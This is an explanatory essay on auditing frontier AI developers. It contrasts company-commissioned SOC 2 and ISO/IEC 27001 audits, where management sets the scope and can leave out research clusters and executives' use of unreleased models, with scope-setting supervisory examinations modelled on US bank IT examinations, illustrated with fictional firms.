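# Examinations scoped by an outside authority as an alternative to company-commissioned audits of AI developers

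## Two ways to check a company, and who sets the scope of each

Outside review of a company takes two main forms. In one, the company hires an auditor and helps decide what the auditor will examine. Most security certificates come from audits of this kind. In the other, a public authority sends its own examiners, who choose what to examine, and the company cannot refuse them. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work this way. The difference matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because the security credentials they show customers come from audits they ordered.

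For example, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (July 28, 2026), a public list, shows which audit programmes cover each of eight business products and two government products. One programme is SOC 2, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the controls around a service. Another is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Customers with an account can read it.

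Suppose a customer logs in and finds a favourable opinion with no exceptions. The customer then asks whether anyone checked what the chief executive can do with a model that OpenAI has trained but not yet released, such as run it without the usual monitoring or order staff to remove its safeguards. The auditor may have tested how staff reach the systems behind ChatGPT, and some of those tests may apply to executives too, which a reader of the full report could find out. But the listed products don't include any unreleased model, so the whole report could be accurate without answering the customer's question. The same goes for other developers. Anthropic, for example, lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems) in an article about its commercial products.

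### Attestation, certification, examination

An attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a company's description of its controls, or its claims about them, meet stated criteria. CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements* calls whoever hires the auditor the "engaging party" and whoever is responsible for what is under review the "responsible party". A company that commissions its own audit plays both roles.

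Certification is a related kind of check. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this field, defines attestation as issuing a statement that something fulfils specified requirements (as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*), and certification as attestation by a third party. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. A certificate records that a management system conforms to a standard, while a full SOC 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results.

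A supervisory examination is a review by a public authority, or by a body with public powers, that decides for itself what to look at and can compel access. (Accountants muddy this by using "examination" for one type of attestation, so a "SOC 2 examination" involves no public authority at all.) Three American examples recur in discussions of AI oversight:

- Bank examiners work for public supervisors such as the Federal Reserve, and go through a bank's books, systems and management to judge whether it is sound and obeys the law.
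- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and inspects them against its safety rules.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and can discipline them.

The PCAOB stands one step further back than the other two, since it checks the checkers.

Four more terms apply to every kind of review. The scope is the systems, people, period and questions that the review covers. The criteria are the standards the reviewer uses to judge what is in scope. The sample is the set of records, events or pieces of work that the reviewer picks to check from everything in scope. A finding is a weakness or breach that the reviewer records and that needs a response. For example, an auditor might check who can copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The scope might be one computing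 cluster from January to June, and the criterion might be that two people approve every grant of access. The auditor might then take a sample of 40 grants from the log and record a finding that three of them had only one approver.

### Seven decisions

Any review comes down to seven decisions, and the two arrangements put most of them in different hands.

| Decision | Company-commissioned attestation | Supervisory examination |
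| --- | --- | --- |
| Who orders the review? | The company | The authority, under powers that a law gives it |
| Who pays? | The company, as the auditor's client | The authority, from taxes or from compulsory fees on the industry |
| Who sets the scope? | The company's management, largely before it hires the auditor | The authority |
| Who sets the criteria? | The company chooses them, usually from a published set | Legislators and the authority |
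| Who picks the sample? | The auditor, within the agreed scope | The examiners, who can widen the scope if something looks wrong |
| Who sees the result? | Management, and the customers and partners entitled to the report | The authority and the company; the public only where the law or the authority allows it |
| Who can force correction? | Nobody, through the report itself; customers can complain or leave | The authority, through orders, penalties or limits on the licence |

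The two columns of the payment row differ less than they seem to, because examined companies pay in both. Nuclear operators' fees cover most of the NRC's budget. But operators can't replace the NRC if they are unhappy with it, the way a company can hire a different auditor the next year.

When a company commissions an audit, the company sets the scope. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), a guide from one of the largest accounting firms, tells management to decide on the services, system, period and type of report before it engages an auditor.

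The criteria row needs qualifying, because the auditor has some say. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older attestation standard that the board has kept, makes the company or client responsible for selecting the criteria, whoever wrote them. The auditor must then refuse the job unless the criteria are objective, measurable, relevant and complete. The company still has a wide choice. In the standard's example, a company that wants a report on customer satisfaction may measure whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, while another may count repeat purchases in the three months after the first one. Either can be suitable, though a business could easily do well on one and badly on the other. The completeness test is also limited, because it covers only omissions that would change a conclusion *about the chosen subject*. If the subject is ChatGPT Enterprise, criteria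 that omit unreleased models can pass.

Who sees the result also varies within the left-hand column. A SOC 2 report is for readers who know the system and its risks well enough to understand it. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) contrasts it with the less familiar SOC for Cybersecurity report, which is suitable for anyone and generally covers a whole organisation's security programme. Accountants therefore do offer something wider than a review of selected products, but the company has to choose to commission it, and management may still limit it to one system or business unit.

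### When the people who set the scope are the risk

Letting management set the scope of an audit does little harm for most threats. Managers fear outside hackers and careless staff about as much as their customers do, and a chief executive who leaves the weakest system out of an audit mostly hurts the company. This is not true of leadership misuse, in which a company's top executives use its models, or its authority over safeguards, for ends that its stated rules or the law forbid. In that case, the audit ought to check the same person who approves its scope, or that person's subordinate.

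A company can leave its executives out of an audit's scope without any bad intent. KPMG advises companies planning a SOC 2 report to survey their senior executives about the risks it should address. The survey is a sensible way to learn what worries the business, but it works poorly for finding out whether the executives are themselves a risk, since few people would name themselves. The customers who ask for these reports mostly want to know whether their data is safe, so companies also face little commercial pressure to examine their executives.

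A better auditor does not make up for a scope that is too narrow. Suppose that 5% of the access grants in a long log broke the rules. A random sample of 25 grants would miss all of the bad ones about 28% of the time, because $0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$, while a sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. Within the scope, then, a larger sample makes the auditor more likely to find a violation. But if the chief executive's special access is on a research cluster outside the scope, no sample will include it, however large. The auditor might hear about it by accident, and a conscientious one would presumably raise it, but nobody should rely on that happening.

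This limit comes from the engagement, not from attestation as a technique. The PCAOB standard allows attestation about behaviour, including corporate governance and compliance with laws. An auditor could in principle attest to a claim such as "no executive can use an unreleased model without a log entry that an independent director sees", which is specific enough to test. A worried board might order such a review, but under the company-commissioned arrangement it happens only if the company asks for it.

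### A narrow scope is different from a dishonest auditor

People who distrust company-commissioned audits often worry that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them. That worry is real, but it is separate from the question of who sets the scope, and it has different remedies. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) illustrates both problems with one example. A developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, the firm agrees to a narrow scope, and the report is favourable. If the firm helped to design those controls, its objectivity is in doubt. If major risks fell outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited result for a broad endorsement. The distinction holds even though Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in more of it and in strict rules about who may provide it.

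The usual remedies for dishonesty target the auditor's incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer they audit. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on what else an auditor can sell to a client. These measures make the auditor more likely to report what it finds, but they don't add any systems to the audit's scope. The PCAOB standard similarly treats independence as a state of mind in which the auditor considers the facts objectively and forms an unbiased conclusion about the subject. An auditor can fully meet that standard even when the client has carefully chosen the subject.

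One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether a completely honest and very able auditor would have reported the problem if given the same engagement on the same terms. If so, the original auditor is at fault; otherwise, the fault is in the terms.

Problems with an auditor's honesty and problems with an audit's scope overlap in one case. Desai raises the possibility that a developer disputes a finding and pushes to narrow the scope after the work has begun. An auditor who gives in compromises both their honesty and the report's scope, but an outside reader will see only the scope.

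An outside authority can also set the scope badly, out of ignorance or because of capture, in which an examiner comes to serve the interests of the examined company or of another power. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Taking the scope away from management removes one reason for leaving out the chief executive, but whoever sets the scope still has to think of including them.

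### Mixed forms

Many real arrangements fit neither column of the table. The best known is the audit of a listed company's accounts. US law requires the audit, the company pays for it, and the auditor reviews claims that management has certified, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. The company chooses its auditor, and a public body inspects the audit firms.

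States have begun to apply this pattern to AI. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of large developers. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects independent auditors of frontier models to behave like financial accounting firms.

In a second, less discussed mixture, a large customer, an insurer or a regulator could order an attestation of an AI developer and write the scope itself. The PCAOB standard allows a party other than the one under review to hire the auditor, provided the hiring party can show who is responsible for the subject. An auditor can also agree to follow a government's requirements when it does the work for a public body's benefit. The hiring party would still need the developer's cooperation, because hiring an auditor doesn't give it the right to enter the developer's building.

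The newest arrangement that combines the two approaches is a voluntary White House accord on frontier models, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

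The accord changes little about the seven decisions. The government got the companies to agree to a review and supplied its theme. The companies hire the auditors and set their own internal standards, and no authority can compel a correction. The risks Mascellino lists under the first layer are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways, but not an executive's own use of a model. The customer's question is most likely to be taken up through the board committee, because independent directors who receive the auditor's reports could ask for the scope to include the chief executive's access, though they would have to do so on their own initiative.

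## Reading a company-commissioned report for what management chose

A SOC 2 report contains management's statements alongside the auditor's, so a patient reader can work out most of what the company decided about its own audit. Companies usually show these reports only to customers, but ANS Group, a British cloud-hosting company, has published its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) online. The report isn't about AI, but it has the same standard parts as a frontier developer's.

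### The company draws the boundary

In its guide, KPMG tells management to settle the services, period and type of report (Type 1 or Type 2) in advance. The company also picks the categories of criteria, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). Audit firms advertise this freedom. Sensiba's *Choosing the Right Trust Services Criteria for Your SOC 2 Audit*, for example, tells companies that "you get to define the scope".

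Hicks and Dettloff (2025), in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, explain that a company needn't include every product and that the focus is typically on the production systems that deliver the service and hold customer information. That is sensible advice for a payroll processor, but a frontier developer that follows it will leave out its training clusters and unreleased models because they don't serve customers yet, even if nobody decided to hide them.

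ANS limited the report to the "Managed Service Solution System" at its Manchester facilities and excluded the cloud hosting it buys from Microsoft Azure. About 250 of ANS's 702 employees work in managed services.

The five categories come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which lists them in the title of its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Processing integrity means that a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Only security is compulsory, and ANS chose no others.

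The professional standard first limits management after the company has picked a category, because the company can't then drop the criteria it expects to fail. Every criterion in the category normally applies unless it is irrelevant to the service. For example, a company that never collects personal data directly can skip the criterion about collecting it. The auditor also has to use suitable criteria, and the AICPA's own criteria count as suitable by definition, so a company that uses them can't weaken them.

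The type of report matters a great deal to anyone interested in a company's conduct. If a company has a rule that two people must approve every grant of access to a model's weights, the auditor in a Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company has described the rule accurately and whether it would work if people followed it. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether people followed the rule over a period, and lists the tests and their results. The Journal of Accountancy article found no generally accepted minimum for the period, though the auditor has to consider whether it is long enough to support an opinion. ANS's report and OpenAI's latest each cover twelve months, and OpenAI's previous report covered January to June 2025. OpenAI's two periods meet without a gap. Gaps are worth checking for in any series of reports, because nobody tests what happens during them.

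### Management describes the system and vouches for it

The company next produces a description of its system, covering infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were new at the time, which require the company to disclose system incidents and its main commitments to customers. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, the description must not omit or distort information that matters to its readers' decisions. The firm also says that the auditor often drafts the description for the company to review, which means the auditor then gives an opinion on text it wrote.

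The rule against misleading descriptions governs how a company describes the systems it includes in the report. A company would break the rule if it included a product and concealed that a subcontractor ran half of it. But a company that plainly says its report covers product A does not mislead readers by omitting system B, unless A depends on B.

The company's commitments to customers also narrow the audit. Many of the AICPA's criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 audit, those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the requirements that the system must meet, including relevant laws and industry guidelines. If a developer has promised to encrypt customers' data and keep staff out of their conversations, the auditor measures its controls against those promises. But if it has promised nothing about how its executives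 use models, and no law covers it, the auditor has little to measure their conduct against, even on systems inside the audit's boundary.

Management also identifies the risks that its controls should address. The risks in ANS's description include changes in "management personnel" but not misconduct by managers.

Finally, management signs a written assertion. At ANS Group, the general manager for security confirmed that the description matched the system and that the controls suited their purpose and worked throughout the year. US standards also allow audits without an assertion, though a SOC 2 report still needs one. In a "direct examination", the auditor measures the subject against the criteria, and the company only has to acknowledge responsibility for the subject (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). Direct examinations are meant for new and complex subjects that companies lack the expertise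 to measure themselves, and a training cluster could well be one.

### The auditor accepts, tests and gives an opinion

An auditor can turn down a job. The contents page of an AICPA guide to SOC 2, which the bookseller World of Books reproduces, lists the checks that inform this decision. The auditor first considers its own independence and its team's competence, then whether the subject is appropriate, whether management is likely to have a reasonable basis for its assertion, whether the criteria are suitable, and whether the commitments in the description are appropriate.

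The Journal of Accountancy article adds that the auditor should consider whether a report on the chosen categories will meet its readers' needs, and whether they are likely to misunderstand it. This is probably the strongest professional check on a narrow scope. An auditor who expected customers to read a report on one product as a verdict on the whole company could press for a wider scope or decline the work. But the article's remedy for misunderstanding is to restrict who may use the report, which does not widen the scope.

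The tests take up most of the finished report, about 125 pages in ANS's case. For each control, the report shows what the auditor did and what the result was. A careful reader will notice whether the auditor inspected records or only asked staff.

One criterion, CC1.2, has the auditor examine the board of directors, which oversees the managers who ordered the audit. It requires that the board "demonstrates independence from management" and oversees internal control. Because CC1.2 is one of the common criteria, which cover security, it applies to every SOC 2 report on a company with a board, whatever else management leaves out. The AICPA's accompanying "points of focus" mention having enough independent directors, with the expertise to ask senior managers probing questions.

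CC1.2 is the most promising criterion in the framework for someone worried about leadership misuse, but it requires little. The points of focus are guidance, and the auditor needn't assess each one. An auditor could reasonably be satisfied with a board charter, a list of directors and minutes that show the board discussing security. The criterion doesn't require anyone to find out whether the directors know what the chief executive does with an unreleased model.

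The auditor forms the opinion last, but it appears near the front of the report. Its three parts match the claims in management's assertion. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. ANS's auditor warns that people can circumvent controls. A determined chief executive could do this more easily than most people.

### Exceptions, qualified opinions and exclusions

ANS received a favourable opinion, yet its report has a section in which management responds to "testing exceptions". An exception is a test in which a control didn't work as described. The auditor can record several and still conclude that the controls worked overall. (The auditor did not check management's responses.)

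A qualified opinion is more serious. The auditor says the claims hold *except* for a stated matter, where either a control failed badly or the auditor couldn't get the evidence. When evidence is missing in a financial audit, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires the auditor to tie the qualification to the possible effects on the accounts, not merely to the limit on its work. If too much evidence is missing, the auditor may give no opinion. The AICPA has a model SOC 2 report for that situation, its *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* with a disclaimer of opinion.

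Leaving a system out of an audit's scope does not affect the auditor's opinion, because the system was never part of the engagement. If a developer's research cluster is in scope and management refuses to hand over the access logs, the auditor has to consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Management can avoid this and still get an unqualified opinion by excluding the cluster from the start, and a reader who turns straight to the opinion will not know that the cluster was excluded.

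Subcontractors are the most common exclusion. The company can include a subcontractor's controls in the report (the "inclusive" method) or carve them out, as ANS did with Azure. The opinion in ANS's report holds only if Azure's controls, which the auditor didn't evaluate, also work. A carve-out is often reasonable, since a large cloud provider commissions its own audits, but the customer then has to read both reports. The broader SOC for Cybersecurity report closes this gap. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, its description must address every control in the security programme, including those that outside firms operate.

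### The same choices in an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit starts from two documents that the company writes. The scope statement defines which parts of the organisation the security management system covers. The Statement of Applicability records which of the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A apply. The standard limits both choices by requiring the company to take account of its dependencies on other organisations when it sets the scope, and to justify each Annex A control it leaves out. A certification body then audits the system within that scope and returns for surveillance audits until the certificate expires.

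The scope of a certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google is broad in some respects and narrow in others. The certificate expired in May 2024, so it is useful only for its wording. All 93 controls apply, and the certificate lists well over a hundred data centres and offices, including London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. But the scope is "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure", and the full definition is in an internal Google manual. A reader can therefore use the list of controls to judge how thoroughly the system covers enterprise services, but not to learn about research done in the same buildings. The certificate also disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance. EY CertifyPoint (2025) similarly limited a later certificate for Google's advertising products to enterprise customers.

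### The case for letting companies commission audits

Attestation is still useful for its original purpose. Before SOC 2, customers who asked about a supplier's security often got an FAQ that the supplier had written without any agreed criteria. In a SOC 2 examination, auditors assess competing suppliers against the same criteria, so customers can compare the results if the scopes match.

A company-commissioned audit is also quick. ANS's auditor signed its report on October 13, 2025, less than eleven weeks after the end of the period it covered, and no legislature had to act first. A limited scope also keeps the price down. Hicks and Dettloff note that each extra category adds to the cost, and a young company that could afford a review of one product might not be able to afford a review of everything it does.

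The auditors are specialists. They must know the subject or bring in someone who does, and The State of AI, an industry site, points out that the firms themselves undergo peer review. (Experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid bear on whether they stay strict with clients.)

Customers can also push for more. Hicks and Dettloff warn companies that well-informed customers may object to a report that looks intentionally narrow, and they urge mature companies to include more than the minimum controls. Customer pressure is the best answer to the complaint that management sets the scope. It works fairly well for customer data, because the customers who would suffer from a leak read the report, but less well when the harm falls on other people. Hicks and Dettloff also encourage companies to tell customers when an expectation seems unnecessary, and a company could easily dismiss a question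 about the chief executive's access to a research model that way, though it might have more trouble doing so with a government buyer.

### What AI developers say about their certificates

OpenAI's public list is the most informative about individual products. Six of its eight business products, including Codex and the API, fall within SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 (a privacy standard). ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence each fall within two of the three. The latest SOC 2 report covers every category except processing integrity. OpenAI's announcement of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate names only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, fewer products than the list now shows. A customer buying Codex therefore has reason to read the certificate itself, which is public, unlike the SOC 2 report.

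Anthropic's article on its commercial products doesn't give the scope or period of its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, and refers readers to its Trust Portal for the documents. A separate article covers consumer plans. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), written for public buyers in Texas, states that Claude for Enterprise runs in a production environment that has had a SOC 2 Type II assessment.

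Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, issued Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* presents such certifications as independent validation of the company's risk frameworks. That is true only in a limited sense, because the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls, as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges. A certifier can confirm that a developer has an orderly process for managing AI risks without testing whether a particular safeguard works or whether an executive can switch it off.

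For Google, the relevant list is Google Cloud's, which was last modified on July 16, 2026. Its SOC and ISO/IEC 27001 entries include the Gemini app, Gemini in Workspace and Generative AI on Vertex AI. The list has no entry for Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models.

Like OpenAI's list, the pages from Anthropic and Google don't mention any training cluster or unreleased model. These omissions are only weak evidence that the reports exclude such systems, because the companies wrote the lists for customers, and some controls, such as staff logins, may protect research systems too. The boundary sections of the full reports would show which systems are covered.

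### An example: the excluded research cluster

Fenwright, a fictional AI developer, sells businesses an assistant called Fen. The company trains its models on a research cluster, where staff already use a much stronger, unreleased model. Management commissions a Type 2 SOC 2 report on Fen and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and both come back clean. A customer who knows where to look could find the following.

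| Part of the report or certificate | What it says | What the customer can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title of the description | "Description of the Fen Assistant System" | The audit covers one product |
| Boundaries of the system | Production environment for Fen; research and development environments excluded | The cluster is outside the audit |
| Infrastructure | Production servers, customer database, staff login service | Research staff may share the login service, so some tests might carry over |
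| Commitments to customers | Encrypt customer data; restrict staff access to conversations | Fenwright has promised nothing about its executives' use of models |
| Tests for CC1.2 | Auditor inspected the board's charter and the minutes of two meetings | The board discusses security, perhaps only for Fen |
| ISO/IEC 27001 scope | "Management system supporting Fen"; all 93 controls apply | All 93 apply to Fen, and none has to apply to the cluster |

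The report in the second row at least mentions the cluster. A less explicit report might not, and the customer would have to notice that the cluster was missing from the infrastructure list.

Whether the auditor could have objected to the exclusion depends on how the cluster connects to Fen. If Fenwright copies customers' conversations to the cluster for training, a description that covered only the production environment would leave out something customers care about, and the auditor ought to insist on changing it. The same might be true if new versions of Fen come straight from the cluster with no check, since someone who tampered with a model there would be tampering with the product. But the unreleased model holds no customer data and plays no part in the service, so Fenwright can leave it out and still describe Fen accurately.

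After reading everything, the customer still can't answer these questions:

- Who can run the unreleased model, and does the chief executive need anyone's approval?
- Does anyone outside the chief executive's control keep and read the logs?
- Who can order staff to remove a safeguard, and would the board hear about it?
- Has any outsider ever examined the cluster under a different engagement?

Because a SOC 2 auditor measures controls against the company's commitments, the customer could ask Fenwright to promise in its contract that an independent director will see a log of every executive's use of its models, released or not. Fenwright would also have to bring the cluster inside the audit's boundary, or next year's auditor couldn't test that commitment. If Fenwright refuses, the customer can buy from another developer, but it can't send anyone to inspect the cluster.

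## How bank examiners plan and run a technology examination

Fenwright's customer had no way to look at the research cluster. US bank supervisors can examine a bank's computer systems as well as its loan books, because Congress has given them that power.

Three federal agencies divide most of the work of examining banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 986 institutions, including the national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines about 2,700 institutions, mainly state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that are members, and the holding companies that own banks.

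### The right to examine banks and their suppliers

The FDIC must conduct a full on-site examination of each bank it supervises at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some small banks, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the FDIC's Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Program* (2023). Examiners don't need to suspect a problem first. The preamble to the OCC and FDIC's rule on examination findings, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), traces this authority to "visitorial powers", which let examiners raise a concern well before a bank breaks any law.

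Under the Bank Service Company Act, the agencies can also examine the technology companies that work for banks. The Federal Regulatory Agencies' *Implementation of Interagency Programs for the Supervision of Technology Service Providers* (2012) describes the procedure. A bank has to tell its supervisor about a new supplier within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. If the agencies don't know the supplier, they can hold a "discovery review" to learn how much harm it could do to its client banks. Suppliers that pose enough risk then get a full examination every 24, 36 or 48 months, which the agencies can't charge them for.

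Examiners can go to a bank's suppliers themselves, so a bank that rents its accounting system can't exclude the supplier from an examination the way ANS excluded Azure in its SOC 2 report.

But the examiners' authority over the supplier depends on its contract with a bank. An AI developer whose assistant does work for banks might fall under the Act, but the examiners would be judging the risk to the banks and would have little reason to ask about a model that no bank uses.

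### Deciding what to look at

Tarn Valley Bank, a fictional state-chartered lender, writes its own payments software and rents its accounting system. The FDIC is about to examine the bank under the Information Technology Risk Examination programme (InTREx), which the agency developed with the Federal Reserve and state supervisors and adopted in 2016.

The FDIC first sends Tarn Valley a 13-question form called the IT Profile. The score places the bank at level A (most complex), B or C, which determines who can lead the examination. Every commissioned FDIC examiner has the training to lead a level C examination, but levels A and B require extra experience. A bank that builds its own software will probably not be placed at level C.

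The lead examiner then sends a request list and uses the documents that come back to write a scope comment, which names the high-risk areas and goes into the planning memorandum for the examination of the whole bank. Nobody at Tarn Valley approves the scope. Management influences it by answering the questionnaire and supplying the documents, but the examiners can add procedures if the answers look incomplete. They can also cut unnecessary work, such as source code checks at a bank that doesn't write software.

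The questions come largely from the IT Examination Handbook of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on common standards. The handbook has ten booklets on subjects such as information security, outsourcing, audit and management. Banks can read it too, so they know the criteria in advance.

Agencies apply the handbook with different degrees of thoroughness. The OCC never adopted InTREx and has its own process. For simple banks, the Federal Reserve uses a version of InTREx with fewer than half of the procedures. In a 2022 survey of state supervisors, 14 of the 40 that answered used a shortened version at least some of the time. (Economists who compared federal and state examiners of the same banks found the federal ones stricter.)

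Companies get advance notice of this kind of examination. Under the interagency procedure for suppliers, the lead examiner submits a strategy at least 150 days before the first activity of a new cycle. The lead examiner also sends the company a request letter at least four weeks before examiners arrive, which would give an executive time to alter a log.

### Testing, and talking to the board

The InTREx work programme has four modules. In each one, examiners work through a list of procedures and comment on what they find. They have to complete every procedure, but they decide how thoroughly to carry out each one. The evidence comes from documents, interviews, direct observation and tests of controls. Examiners use their comments to rate several "decision factors", and then use their judgement to rate the module as a whole.

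Suppose an FDIC examiner checking the accounts on Tarn Valley's payments system finds that the chief executive has an administrator account that nobody reviews. A SOC 2 auditor might have found it too, if the system was in scope. The examiner can then ask whether the chief executive has similar accounts on other systems, without needing a new contract.

The Federal Reserve also does off-site work on large banks between examinations. Its staff meet managers regularly and read the bank's internal risk reports, and what they learn can change the scope of the next review. They also run "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask the same questions at several banks to compare the answers.

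The Federal Regulatory Agencies set a sequence of meetings for examinations of suppliers. The lead examiner first meets senior managers to discuss concerns from earlier work and planned changes to systems. Before the closing meeting, examiners go over every finding with lower and middle managers, which gives the people who run the systems a chance to correct mistakes. They then present the results to senior managers and ask them to commit to fixes. If the overall rating is 3 or worse, the lead examiner must also meet the board of directors.

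The draft report is due within 45 days of the closing meeting, and the supervisory office has another 15 days to approve it. The report goes out with a letter to the board that asks the directors to review it and record the review in their minutes. This is one of the most useful parts of the procedure for someone worried about leadership misuse, because the chief executive doesn't decide what the directors hear.

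### Examiners rate the managers

Examiners sum up their work with the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT), which has four components and a scale from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).

| Component | What examiners judge | What they might find at Tarn Valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Whether auditors can detect significant risks and report them to the board | The internal auditor has never tested administrator accounts |
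| Management | How well the board and executives oversee technology and fix known problems | The directors didn't know about the chief executive's account |
| Development and acquisition | How the bank builds, buys and installs systems | A second programmer reviews every change to the payments software |
| Support and delivery | Whether systems run securely and reliably | The bank keeps logs of administrators' actions, but staff seldom read them |

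Suppose the examiners give Tarn Valley a 3 for audit, a 3 for management and a 2 for each of the others. They don't set the overall rating by averaging these scores, which would give 2.5. According to the Federal Reserve's *Rating Systems*, an inadequate audit function would normally justify an overall rating of 3 to 5 by itself, because nobody can then readily verify the integrity of the systems.

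Bank examiners grade a bank's executives under the management component, which has no real equivalent in a company-commissioned audit. Even under criterion CC1.2, a SOC 2 auditor doesn't grade the executives who hired it. Bank examiners look at whether managers follow the bank's own policies and correct problems on time, and at how well managers and directors control risk. A rating of 3 can cover managers who "may be unwilling or incapable" of dealing with deficiencies, so examiners don't have to attribute every failure to a shortage of time or staff.

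The overall URSIT rating also affects the bank's deposit insurance premium. Examiners use it when they set the management part of CAMELS, the six-part rating of a bank's general soundness, and CAMELS ratings help determine the premium.

A management rating is mostly a judgement of competence and oversight, so an executive who secretly misused a well-run system could keep a good rating until someone found out.

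### Using other people's audits

Examiners don't repeat work that a competent auditor has already done. InTREx lets them use control tests by internal or external auditors, and examiners of suppliers read audit reports and third-party reviews when planning an examination. A SOC 2 report can serve as evidence, but it doesn't determine the examination's scope or conclusion.

How much examiners can rely on a bank's auditors depends on the audit rating. If the rating is 1, they may rely on the auditors substantially. At 2 they may rely on them but sometimes need extra checks, at 3 they must be cautious, and at 4 or 5 they can't rely on them at all. Tarn Valley's examiners therefore have to assess the internal auditor before they can use the auditor's statement that access controls work. Among other things, they check whether the auditor is independent and whether the audit plan covers the important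 systems. An examiner who does this properly would notice if management had made the audit's scope too narrow.

### From a finding to an order

The main kind of finding is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a concern serious enough to go to the board, which the bank has to correct. Until recently, the FDIC called it a "matter requiring board attention". The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA).

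If a bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can take informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding, which is an agreed list of corrections. The next step is formal action under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. An agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, impose daily fines, remove an individual from the industry or, in the FDIC's case, end the bank's deposit insurance.

An agency needs a legal ground for a formal order, such as a violation of law, a breach of fiduciary duty or an "unsafe or unsound practice". Although a bank is obliged to correct an MRA, failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice under the 2026 rule. The agency has to show that the underlying weakness is bad enough to qualify.

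### Why outsiders don't see the results

Examination reports, ratings and related records are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the supervisor, and the bank can't publish them. A technology supplier's board receives the rating and the open section of the report. Client banks receive only the open section, and the agencies keep a confidential section containing proprietary matters and supporting detail. The letter to the board warns of criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure.

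The agencies automatically send the open section to client banks if the supplier's rating is 4 or 5, and sometimes if it is 3. Otherwise a client has to ask, so a bank that receives the report without asking can infer that the rating is 3, 4 or 5. A bank that is only considering the supplier can't get the report, because the agencies' authority to share it comes from existing contracts. SOC 2 reports are nearly the reverse, because suppliers buy them in large part to win new customers.

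There are good reasons for the secrecy. News of a poor rating could set off withdrawals from a bank that still had time to recover, and a list of unpatched systems would help attackers. Managers may also be more candid if their answers won't appear in the press. The records still need guarding, as the theft of examiners' email at the OCC showed. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether examiners found a problem and let it go. They usually find out only when an inspector general audits the agency or a bank fails.

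### Ten examinations under InTREx

In its January 2023 audit, the FDIC Office of Inspector General reviewed ten of the agency's technology examinations and found that only one had followed InTREx procedures. In seven, examiners hadn't documented work on required procedures, such as those covering the bank's oversight of information security or its suppliers. In four, they had left decision factors blank, and one of those had no ratings for any of the five factors in the support and delivery module.

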